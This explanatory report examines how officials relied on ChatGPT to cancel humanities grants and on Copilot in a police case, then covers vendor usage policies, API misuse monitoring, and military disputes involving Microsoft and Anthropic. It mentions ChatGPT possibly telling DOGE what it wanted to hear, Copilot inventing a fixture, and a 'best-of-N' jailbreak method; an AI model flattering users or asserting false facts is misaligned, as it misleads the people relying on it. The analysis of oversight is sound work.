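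DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, so officials cancelled roughly 97%. Most of the surviving grants were for archives, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. The lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings and DOGE's own choices, so 97% isn't the share that ChatGPT flagged. McDonald's email also suggests that officials sometimes cancelled a grant even when its rationale had no link to DEI. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear at various points that they wanted to end any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

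Grant holders had planned their work around the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor with a $60,000 award for a book about a temple theft, says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. DOGE cancelled the award four weeks before it was to start.

### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She had explained in an earlier ruling that the government seemed to have targeted projects for their viewpoints and their association with the previous administration. The cancellations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The plaintiffs had based this claim on the use of race, gender and similar characteristics to select grants. Finally, the cancellations were *ultra vires*, or beyond the officials' legal powers,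 because Congress had given authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair, acting with the council's advice, and none to DOGE.

The government argued that ChatGPT, rather than officials, had decided which grants related to DEI. McMahon rejected this, as IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reported. She wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project" and that using it "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor gives the government freedom to engage in it. That seems plainly right, since Fox chose the tool, wrote the question and decided what to do with the answers. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the government's other claim, that McDonald had made the final decisions, because McDonald hadn't heard about ChatGPT.

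The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record, and none of them mentioned AI. The evidence about ChatGPT came out only after McMahon ordered the government to look again and it found about 3,700 more documents. The letters to grant holders hadn't mentioned ChatGPT or DEI either, only the president's agenda and the agency's priorities, so a grant holder with only the letter could not have known to complain that ChatGPT had misread the project.

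According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, McMahon permanently barred the government from giving any effect to the cancellations, and the NEH has begun restoring grants. The government must withdraw its letters but doesn't have to pay the money immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

It is unclear whether the government has appealed. Its best argument on appeal may be that the case was in the wrong court. A separate federal court hears claims for money under government contracts, and in two emergency orders in 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that some disputes over cancelled grants belong there. McMahon held that those orders didn't apply, because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's powers instead of the terms of their grants. An appeals court could disagree with her about that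 without approving of how DOGE chose which grants to cancel.

### A false fact and an undefined criterion

Copilot made a factual error that anyone could have found and confirmed by looking up West Ham's fixtures. Many of ChatGPT's answers about the grants were harder to check because the question had no settled meaning.

Whether the study of the Uyghurs or the history of American women in Paris relates to DEI depends on the definition. The Uyghur study does if DEI covers any research about an ethnic minority, but not if it means programmes that train staff or recruit people from under-represented groups. ChatGPT had to use some definition to answer, and it may not have used the same one each time. The words "at all" also made it more likely to count faint connections. But it is hard to think of any definition of DEI that would include the plastics history.

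Using a model to apply an undefined standard is itself a misapplication, even if every answer is defensible under some definition. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all depend on knowing which cases really have the condition. Doctors may disagree about how to define sepsis, but once a hospital picks a definition, it can count a model's errors. Without a definition of DEI, nobody could count ChatGPT's errors, so no test could have shown whether it was good at this job.

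Fox could have based a definition on the president's order, which directed agencies to identify recipients of money to "provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities. That wording is much narrower than asking what relates to DEI at all. He could then have asked two people who knew the humanities to apply the definition separately to 100 grants, revised it if they often disagreed, and compared ChatGPT's answers with theirs once they agreed. This would not have solved the legal problems, but it would probably have exposed answers like the one about plastics within a day.

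The lack of a definition did more harm because there were so many grants. Even with a definition and 95% accuracy, ChatGPT would have misclassified about 58 of the 1,162 grants. Reading each application for ten minutes would have taken about 194 hours, or roughly a week for five people. That isn't much work for a decision about $100 million, but Cavanaugh complained in his testimony that the process had been "dragging out for two or three weeks".

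Fox also used ChatGPT only on grants that the staff had cleared, to find more that he could cancel. Its mistakes could therefore add grants to the list, but using it this way could not remove any that the staff had wrongly rated as high.

### Are the officials alone to blame?

One could object that neither case is a failure of AI, because Microsoft and OpenAI sold general-purpose assistants and officials chose to rely on them for serious decisions without checking the results. By the same reasoning, a person who copies a false claim from a website into an official report can't blame the company that made the browser.

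For the grants, the objection is largely right. DOGE would have lacked the legal power to cancel them even if every rationale had been excellent. Its employees wanted to cancel grants quickly and overruled the agency's acting chair when he objected. Fox had already picked targets with a keyword search, and he could have used other crude methods if ChatGPT had refused to help. Before anyone told her about ChatGPT, McMahon had also found that the free speech claim was likely to succeed.

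McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed what DOGE wanted and given reasons to please it. Models do sometimes tell users what they seem to want to hear. But the question's broad wording is enough to explain many of the answers, and its format did not let ChatGPT ask what Fox meant. The answers about plastics and the flap books were still model errors.

A better model might even have made the cancellations harder to challenge. Fox's keyword lists could show only that a word appeared in a description. ChatGPT produced what looked like an individual reason for each grant, although nobody had considered the grants individually. Some of the reasons were so poor that McDonald could see they made no sense. A more capable model answering the same loose question would probably have produced more persuasive reasons.

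The objection is weaker for the police case. Copilot gave a false answer to a simple factual question, the kind people use such an assistant to answer. Unlike a web browser, which displays pages that other people wrote, Copilot composed the false sentence itself. A staff member could have prevented the error by looking up the fixture, but a more accurate model would also have prevented it, so Copilot's answer was still a failure even if the staff member was also at fault.

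The police were still responsible for what followed. Microsoft had no part in the decisions to use Copilot without authorisation, to bypass the intelligence unit or to tell MPs that the force did not use AI. If Copilot had answered correctly about West Ham, the force's other errors would have remained, and the ban would very likely have gone ahead.

### What the vendors could have foreseen

Microsoft knew that Copilot could be wrong, since it encourages users to review the sources. It could also expect police officers to use Copilot, because forces in England and Wales can get it through a national agreement with Microsoft, according to the College of Policing. The College now offers officers an online course built around the rule "Use. Check. Own." The search in this case was unauthorised, so it may have been unrelated to that agreement. But a vendor that supplies police forces can reasonably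 expect some of their staff to put an answer into a report without checking it. The danger was public knowledge by then. In October 2025, the month of the ban, the consulting firm Deloitte had to refund part of its fee for a $290,000 report to the Australian government because the report contained non-existent research papers and court judgments generated by AI.

Like the warnings on face search results, Microsoft's reminder to check sources reaches only the person using the tool. When someone copies a sentence from Copilot into a report, the links and the notice can easily be left out, and the safety advisory group then sees only a statement from the police. Microsoft could reduce this risk by marking sentences that none of the linked pages support, or by attaching the source to any text that a user copies. These features would help a careless user more than a reminder does, though a user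 in a hurry could still delete the marks or sources. Microsoft's recorded response was to try to reproduce the error and ask the police for information.

OpenAI could have foreseen that customers would use ChatGPT to sort large numbers of documents with a yes-or-no question, an obvious use for a model that reads text. It would have been harder to recognise what this customer was doing. Fox's question didn't mention money or cancellations, and a librarian could send the same question about 1,162 books to compile a reading list. OpenAI has a rule on high-stakes automation, but neither the question nor the grant descriptions showed what depended on the answers. OpenAI also can't define DEI for every customer, although it could train ChatGPT to point out when a yes-or-no answer depends on an undefined term.

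It is unclear whether OpenAI took any action over Fox's use of ChatGPT. The plaintiffs sued only the government and its officials, so the court did not have to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen or done.

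## What usage policies forbid and what vendors can see

A usage policy is the set of contractual rules a vendor attaches to its models, and a customer who breaks them can lose access. Most of the rules cover requests that are harmful in themselves, such as asking for malware or help with a weapon. Fewer cover what a customer does with an ordinary answer, as when officials use one to cancel a grant. Vendors have much more trouble enforcing these rules because they can inspect the question and the answer but rarely see what happens next.

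### From approving products to watching traffic

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it initially required developers to get its approval for every application before launch. It asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. OpenAI also said it sold access instead of releasing the model partly to control misuse, because it could not withdraw a released model if harmful uses turned up later.

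On the form, OpenAI asked for a description of the app's main use, an account of its safeguards and a video of it handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. The company aimed to reply within two business days. A developer called Cents asked on its forum whether a tool that only formatted documents needed approval, and was told that anyone serving outputs to more than five people had to apply, even if those people were colleagues. A ministry that built an internal tool for its grants office would therefore have had to describe it to OpenAI first.

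The company loosened this process in stages. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for access when tens of thousands of developers were already on the platform, but it still reviewed applications before launch. By late October 2022, developers could launch as soon as they had submitted a shorter form. OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences, a recording of under two minutes and confirmation that the product followed the rules. Developers also had to send an ID for each end user, so that OpenAI could tell one person's requests from another's. On 9 November 2022 it ended registration. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company would instead use "a combination of automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations".

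In the old reviews, staff could judge only what a developer told them, and the developer could change the product a week later. The reviews would not have helped with the humanities grants, because Justin Fox pasted his question into ChatGPT and built no application. But the form did collect who would rely on the output and whether a person would check it, which traffic doesn't show.

### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes decisions

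OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) barred customers from using its models for "high risk government decision-making", a phrase the company did not define. Customers also could not use the models to tell people whether they had a particular health condition, and consumer products in medicine, finance and law had to carry a disclaimer.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) became more specific on 29 October 2025. The new wording forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in thirteen sensitive areas, including employment, credit, medicine, law enforcement and essential government services. In a statement that Amnesty International published, OpenAI (2026) maintains that its policies have "long prohibited" such automation. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* contains a similar rule for ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

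Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's rule has covered high-stakes "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". The list of areas now begins with "such as", so a customer can no longer argue that it is exempt because its field isn't listed. The change matters most for agents. An agent that submits a benefits form with the wrong income can do a lot of damage without anyone making what they would call a decision. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes to the high-stakes rule as a clarification. The policy now also requires police to get approval before using OpenAI's services for law enforcement, whereas the 2025 text required approval only for national security and intelligence.

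A research grant is not really an essential government service, so the 2025 wording might not have covered the grant cancellations. The 2026 wording fits them better, since losing a year's funding surely affects a consequential interest. The requirement for human review is the weaker part of the rule because OpenAI doesn't define it in the policy. Fox could have argued that he reviewed ChatGPT's answers when he copied them into his lists.

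### Anthropic's high-risk requirements

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using its Claude models to make automated decisions about who got a loan, a job or a home. In June 2024, Anthropic replaced this ban with conditions. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) let customers use Claude to screen résumés, approve loans or process insurance claims if a qualified professional reviewed each decision about a person and the customer disclosed its use of AI.

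The company then appeared to narrow these conditions. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that from 15 September 2025 they applied only when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. This made it unclear whether they covered hiring, because an employer that ranks applicants on an internal screen does not show them the model's outputs. The clause itself, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, covered decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers", which should include job applicants. An employer who read only the announcement could easily have concluded that it was exempt.

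That limit is gone from the current text, which took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now applies the requirements to anyone who uses the company's products to make a high-risk recommendation in one of eleven areas, including employment, which expressly covers screening, ranking and rejecting candidates. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic specifies that the reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it. The reviewer must also review the output "meaningfully", and the customer must tell the person concerned that AI helped produce the decision. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but for internal hiring tools this change looks like a real extension of what the company announced in 2025.

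Anthropic doesn't require human review when a customer pays an insurance claim or grants a benefit in full, because nobody loses by it. Internal summaries and analysis are also exempt if they aren't the final recommendation. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) noted that journalism, which was on the 2024 list, is no longer there. Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about police and courts. Customers may not use Claude to make or even suggest decisions to investigate, arrest or charge someone, even if a human reviews them. Anthropic can agree different terms with government customers, and a disagreement over such terms led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

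Google has a rule much like OpenAI's. Since December 2024, its generative AI prohibited-use policy has required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm a person's rights in areas such as employment, health care and social welfare. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, has no equivalent. It forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine or law and unlawful discrimination in jobs, credit and housing, most of which is already illegal. An employer that let Llama reject job applicants without human review would probably comply with the licence as long as it didn't discriminate.

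### How API monitoring works

When a customer's software calls a model, the vendor's servers receive the whole prompt, which usually includes the customer's standing instructions, the user's message, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. The vendor also knows which account is paying, how many requests it sends and when.

Classifiers inspect this material first. A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores a text for signs of a particular violation. If the score is high enough, the vendor can block the answer or flag the account for review. Anthropic says in its policy that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

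One reason for this caution is that violations are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations broke the company's election rules. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. In 10 million conversations, it would flag 180 real violations and about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be real violations. A vendor that suspended every flagged account would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

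For this reason, vendors have staff look at some of the flagged material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a process in which some cases go to human reviewers and others can be dismissed as low-risk. If OpenAI finds a bannable offence, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Anthropic also lists milder measures, such as warning customers or limiting how much they can use the model.

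Vendors occasionally report chats to the police. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported a chat in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office in Florida, and deputies arrested her at home.

Vendors can detect some violations only by looking across many requests. In a "best-of-N" attack, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), explains that each version may look like a normal question and that the intention becomes clear only when the versions are compared. To compare them, the vendor has to keep the requests for a while.

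### One request, two uses

Suppose an employer's software sends a model a job applicant's file with the instruction "Summarise this person's experience in 100 words." At one company, a recruiter reads the summary, opens the file if anything seems odd and decides whom to interview. At another, a script searches the summary for the words "team leader" and emails a rejection to every applicant whose summary lacks them. Some of those applicants have led teams, but their summaries left this out to stay within 100 words. The two companies can send identical requests and get identical summaries, so no classifier that sees only the text could distinguish the two uses.

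The first company complies with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. The second has automated a rejection without human review, which OpenAI forbids. Under Anthropic's policy, it might argue that the model only wrote an internal summary and that a fixed rule did the rejecting, since the policy lists both activities as exemptions. This argument seems weak because the exemption for fixed rules applies only if the model exercises no judgment about the individual, and here the model decided which parts of a career were worth mentioning.

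API traffic gives vendors some hints about how customers use a model. If 4,000 files arrive at 3 a.m. with an instruction to answer only "advance" or "reject", the customer is probably automating something, but a recruiter might still read the results in the morning. Agents can make the vendor's job easier, because an agent that sends the rejection emails itself has to request that step through the API. Even then, the employer's software may hold each email until somebody approves it, and the vendor would not see the approval.

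The vendor needs facts about the workplace to tell the two companies apart. It could ask customers to declare who reads the summaries, who has the power to reject an applicant and what happens to files that nobody opens. Customers can lie, but a false declaration would be easier to prove than a vague breach of policy, and completing one might make an honest employer realise that nobody was checking.

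An audit could test the declaration. The auditor might pick 200 rejections at random and check the employer's logs to see whether anyone opened the applicant's file before the email went out. If someone had done so in all 200 cases, the share of unopened files among all rejections would probably be below 1.5%. But a reviewer can open a file without reading it, and one who never overrules the model may have a very good model or may just be clicking "approve". To find out, the auditor could plant a few summaries that leave out an obvious qualification and count how many the reviewers catch.

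Vendors already question some customers in this way. OpenAI requires prior approval for police and national security uses, and for companies that give others direct access to its models. Anthropic runs verification programmes for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences who want adjusted safeguards. Neither company's usage policy contains a similar check for hiring, lending or public benefits. Reviewing every application again would be impractical, but vendors could reasonably ask customers for a declaration in the high-stakes areas they have already listed. They have little incentive to do so, since a written exclusion can reduce a vendor's duties under EU law even if the vendor never checks whether customers comply.

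### Where the vendor loses sight

How much a vendor can inspect depends on how the customer gets the model.

| Access | What reaches the vendor | Who can inspect the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's API | Requests and answers, which it may store | Vendor |
| Vendor's API with zero data retention | Requests and answers, which it does not store afterwards | Vendor, mainly during the conversation |
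| Cloud company's service | Depends on the arrangement, and may be nothing | Often only the cloud company |
| Isolated network | Nothing, unless the customer shares records | Customer |
| Downloaded model | Nothing | Customer |

Zero data retention means that the vendor doesn't store a customer's requests and outputs after responding. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*, explains that software can still scan each session for harmful activity without a person reading it. But if the vendor becomes suspicious a week later, it has no stored sessions to review, and it can't easily connect one session with the next.

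In 2026, vendors began competing over how much customer data they keep. From 9 June, Anthropic required business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, even if they previously had zero data retention. Many were unhappy. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (The American Bazaar, 2026) describes it as a way to detect misuse while protecting customers' data. According to Сизов, an automated system looks for signs of abuse across several conversations, while OpenAI keeps none of the customer's data. The system presumably has to store something between conversations, perhaps a risk score.

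Anthropic responded the next day that it would still want 30 days of data, but customers could store it in their own cloud accounts. The company would run automated monitoring there, and TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported that it would analyse some of the data if there was "substantial evidence" of misuse. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) confirmed that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

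Both systems should help against attacks spread over many requests, but they would be of little use against the employer with the script, because 30 days of summaries contain no more information about the rejection emails than a single summary does.

Anthropic's policy also binds customers who buy Claude through cloud providers and resellers, but Anthropic can't necessarily check whether they comply. Amazon, for instance, designed its Bedrock service so that the companies whose models it offered could not read customers' prompts. Similarly, if a software integrator serves 300 clinics through one account, the vendor may see only a single large customer. OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries would not reveal the clinics, because it exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features.

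Armed forces and intelligence agencies can run models on networks with no outside connection, where the vendor knows only what they choose to tell it about their use. OpenAI and Meta likewise rely on users to tell them how they use downloaded copies of Whisper and Llama. Meta's licence lets it order a customer who breaks the terms to delete the model, but Meta would first have to learn of the breach.

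### What vendors learn from their traffic

Vendors often know more about their customers as a group than about any one of them. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying conversations without having staff read them. Claude extracts the topic of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups conversations with similar topics, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that are too small and checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst can therefore learn that many people want help with their résumés without seeing anybody's résumé. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

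Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers, which had wrongly flagged job seekers asking about their own résumés and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. It found a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation had looked like a violation.

Anthropic used a tool called Anthropic Insights to analyze political conversations before the 2026 midterm elections. The company examined 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. The share that broke the election rules was 0.002%, but that figure is very rough because it would be at most five conversations in a sample of this size.

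Business traffic is more relevant to hiring or lending. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of the API conversations it had sampled showed a pattern of automation, in which the customer hands over a whole task, compared with about half in the consumer app. Anthropic therefore knows that its business customers mostly delegate whole tasks, but it can't tell from these conversations whether anyone checked the results, because any checking would have happened after the conversation ended.

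Such findings weaken a vendor's claim that it could not have foreseen a use. If Clio showed a large group of conversations in which employers ranked applicants, Anthropic would know about this use even if it could not tell whether anyone reviewed the rankings. It could then test Claude on that task or write to customers who appeared to be doing it.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

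OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers considerably, because such conversations are so rare. But even a tenth of its estimate would be 120,000 suicidal users a week. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, and after counting these conversations it could hardly treat crisis support as an unexpected use. It said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the model's responses. OpenAI could at least look for this problem in what users wrote, which it can't do with an employer's rejection emails.

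### What outsiders know about enforcement

Kevin Klyman of Stanford University compared the usage policies of 30 AI developers in 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions, but he found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them. He also warned that very strict enforcement could block beneficial uses and independent research.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues tested enforcement more directly in 2025. They examined 782 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and offer in OpenAI's store. They used software to question each one and judge whether its answers complied with OpenAI's policies. The software found signs of a violation in 58.7% of the GPTs. Most of the problems came from the underlying model rather than users' changes. The sample covered only romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs, so the rate may not hold for the whole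 store. Still, these were public products on OpenAI's own platform, where enforcement should have been easiest.

That test concerned answers that break a rule in themselves. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn how often a vendor notices a customer skipping human review, because the traffic and the customer's procedures are private. OpenAI's policy also bans "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who set up a fake hiring system to see whether OpenAI would intervene could lose access. Vendors could publish useful figures without naming anyone, such as how many customers they had warned or suspended under the high-stakes rule and how they learned of the cases.

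### Closer monitoring and its costs

Customers have good reasons to keep vendors from reading their traffic. A hospital's prompts may contain medical records, and an engineering firm's may contain designs it hasn't patented. Nvidia and Palantir are among the companies that have restricted their use of advanced models over such concerns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

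Stored conversations can also end up in places neither the vendor nor the customer intended. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

If the threat that led to the Florida arrest was serious, monitoring may have prevented a shooting. But a vendor that misreads a joke or a scene from a novel may send armed officers to an innocent person's door. People who know this may stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, which would be a loss if the chatbot would have directed them to help.

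Strict monitoring can even reduce what vendors see if it drives customers away. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data and are turning to open models. When a customer moves from an API to a downloaded model, the vendor can no longer see any of its traffic. Some of these customers may have something to hide, but most probably just want to protect confidential information.

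Some loss of privacy seems justified for cyberattacks and weapons, because the evidence is often in the conversations and the harm could be enormous. The case for reading more conversations is much weaker when the concern is a hiring or benefits decision that nobody reviewed. The vendor would collect much personal information about applicants and still not learn whether anyone had opened their files. It could learn this more directly from a customer's declaration of how it uses the model, which would reveal far less about the applicants.

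Audits have drawbacks too. An auditor would see how an employer chooses its staff or how an insurer assesses claims, and both may be trade secrets. An independent auditor could reduce the exposure by keeping the details confidential and telling the vendor only whether the customer complied. Small customers would struggle to pay for audits, so vendors might have to reserve them for customers that make many decisions.

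Competition is probably a bigger obstacle than confidentiality. OpenAI announced its alternative ten weeks after Anthropic's retention rule took effect, and Anthropic made concessions within a day. If only one vendor demanded audits, it could expect rivals to offer its customers a model without them.

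## Two vendors and their military customers

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are among the customers vendors can observe least, and they want some of the uses that vendors forbid. In August 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, and the US government tried to shut the company out of federal work. Both disputes were about tasks the vendor had ruled out for a general-purpose product, and neither began with a wrong answer from a model.

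### Palestinian phone calls on Azure

Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, where customers rent storage, computing power and AI services such as translation. Microsoft doesn't need to know what their files contain. Common Dreams relayed a 6 August 2025 report by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call that Unit 8200 of the Israeli military stored millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls a day on Azure. Unit 8200 does much the same work as America's National Security Agency. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

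Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. The Associated Press reported in Fortune that Microsoft had neither named the outside firm nor released the firm's report.

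### How Microsoft investigated

Nine days after the newspaper reports, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open any of the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, the company's president, Brad Smith, explained that Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation.

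Billing records show how much data a customer stores and which services it uses, because a cloud company charges for both. If a customer recorded a million three-minute phone calls a day at ordinary telephone quality (64 kilobits per second), each call would take up about 1.4 megabytes, and the archive would grow by about 1.4 terabytes a day, or more than 500 terabytes a year. The bills would show this growth, and heavy use of a translation service would suggest that the files contained speech or text. But 27 security cameras filming around the clock at 5 megabits per second would produce about the same amount of data. Billing records are therefore much more useful for supporting a specific allegation than for identifying misuse that no one has yet alleged.

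Microsoft used them in roughly that way. On 25 September 2025, Smith told staff that the review had found evidence for "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. He thanked The Guardian, some of whose sources outside Microsoft had "information we could not access". He said Microsoft could not access it because of its privacy commitments to customers.

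The promise matters a lot to other customers, because a vendor that opened a ministry's files over a newspaper article might open a hospital's files for the same reason. But the promise also meant that nobody at Microsoft checked what was in the archive. The Decoder listed the archive's contents among the questions that the finished investigation left unanswered.

It is harder to say what Microsoft should have known earlier. In its first review, the company looked mainly for evidence that its products had harmed people, while in the second it was looking for a specific use by a named unit. Microsoft has said that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other senior executives did not know Unit 8200 was storing intercepted calls on Azure. However, several employees who helped manage projects with the unit had served in it or were reservists, according to an account of The Guardian's reporting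 posted by Palestina Komitee. Some of them may have known or guessed what the storage was for. Even without their help, Microsoft could have foreseen that a military intelligence agency might use rented storage for intercepted communications.

### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions belonging to a unit of the defence ministry. Smith did not name the subscriptions and said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. The company discussed the suspension with the ministry and let it submit evidence that its use had complied with the terms.

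The recordings probably still exist. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, but does not confirm whether it did. If the ministry moved the data, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance.

The cut-off may also have complicated the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, who is accused of taking part in the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* in October 2026. Prosecutors are relying on six recordings, and al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt their authentication.

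Microsoft's final report left the findings of September 2025 unchanged and announced five changes to its practice:

- a stricter review before it signs contracts related to national security;
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments;
- periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project changes or a conflict breaks out;
- more guidance for staff on acceptable use;
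- more ways for employees to report concerns, including an anonymous channel.

The change on clearances may matter more than it seems, because an employee with a foreign clearance may know exactly what a project is for and be legally unable to tell head office. Periodic reviews should also help, since a contract that looked harmless in peacetime may not be in a war. But Microsoft did not promise to inspect customers' content or let an independent auditor do so, and it will still depend heavily on people coming forward.

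Outsiders have struggled to learn more. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to make Microsoft assess how well its human rights checks work, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and four other groups asked the company to publish its findings. Reports emerged soon afterwards that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business. EFF complained that the public had to guess whether the investigation was the reason. Microsoft's final report does not mention any departures.

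### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. That July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

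In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin described what followed in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* tracks a separate case in Washington.

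| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders staff to put "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
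| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her in San Francisco |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to pause the designation before it |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
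| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so two courts were involved. At the meeting on 24 February, he had also threatened to do nearly the opposite and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood.

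### "Not ready" and "not right"

Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for its refusal, and they call for different responses.

One of Anthropic's arguments was that Claude could not do these jobs safely. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is an argument about deployment-context shift. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, knew of no evidence that it could choose human targets safely, and did not want a customer to find out in combat whether it could. Better test results could disprove the argument, and it might not apply to a better model.

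The other was that some uses are wrong however well the model performs. Amodei wrote that AI can in some cases "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Anthropic opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

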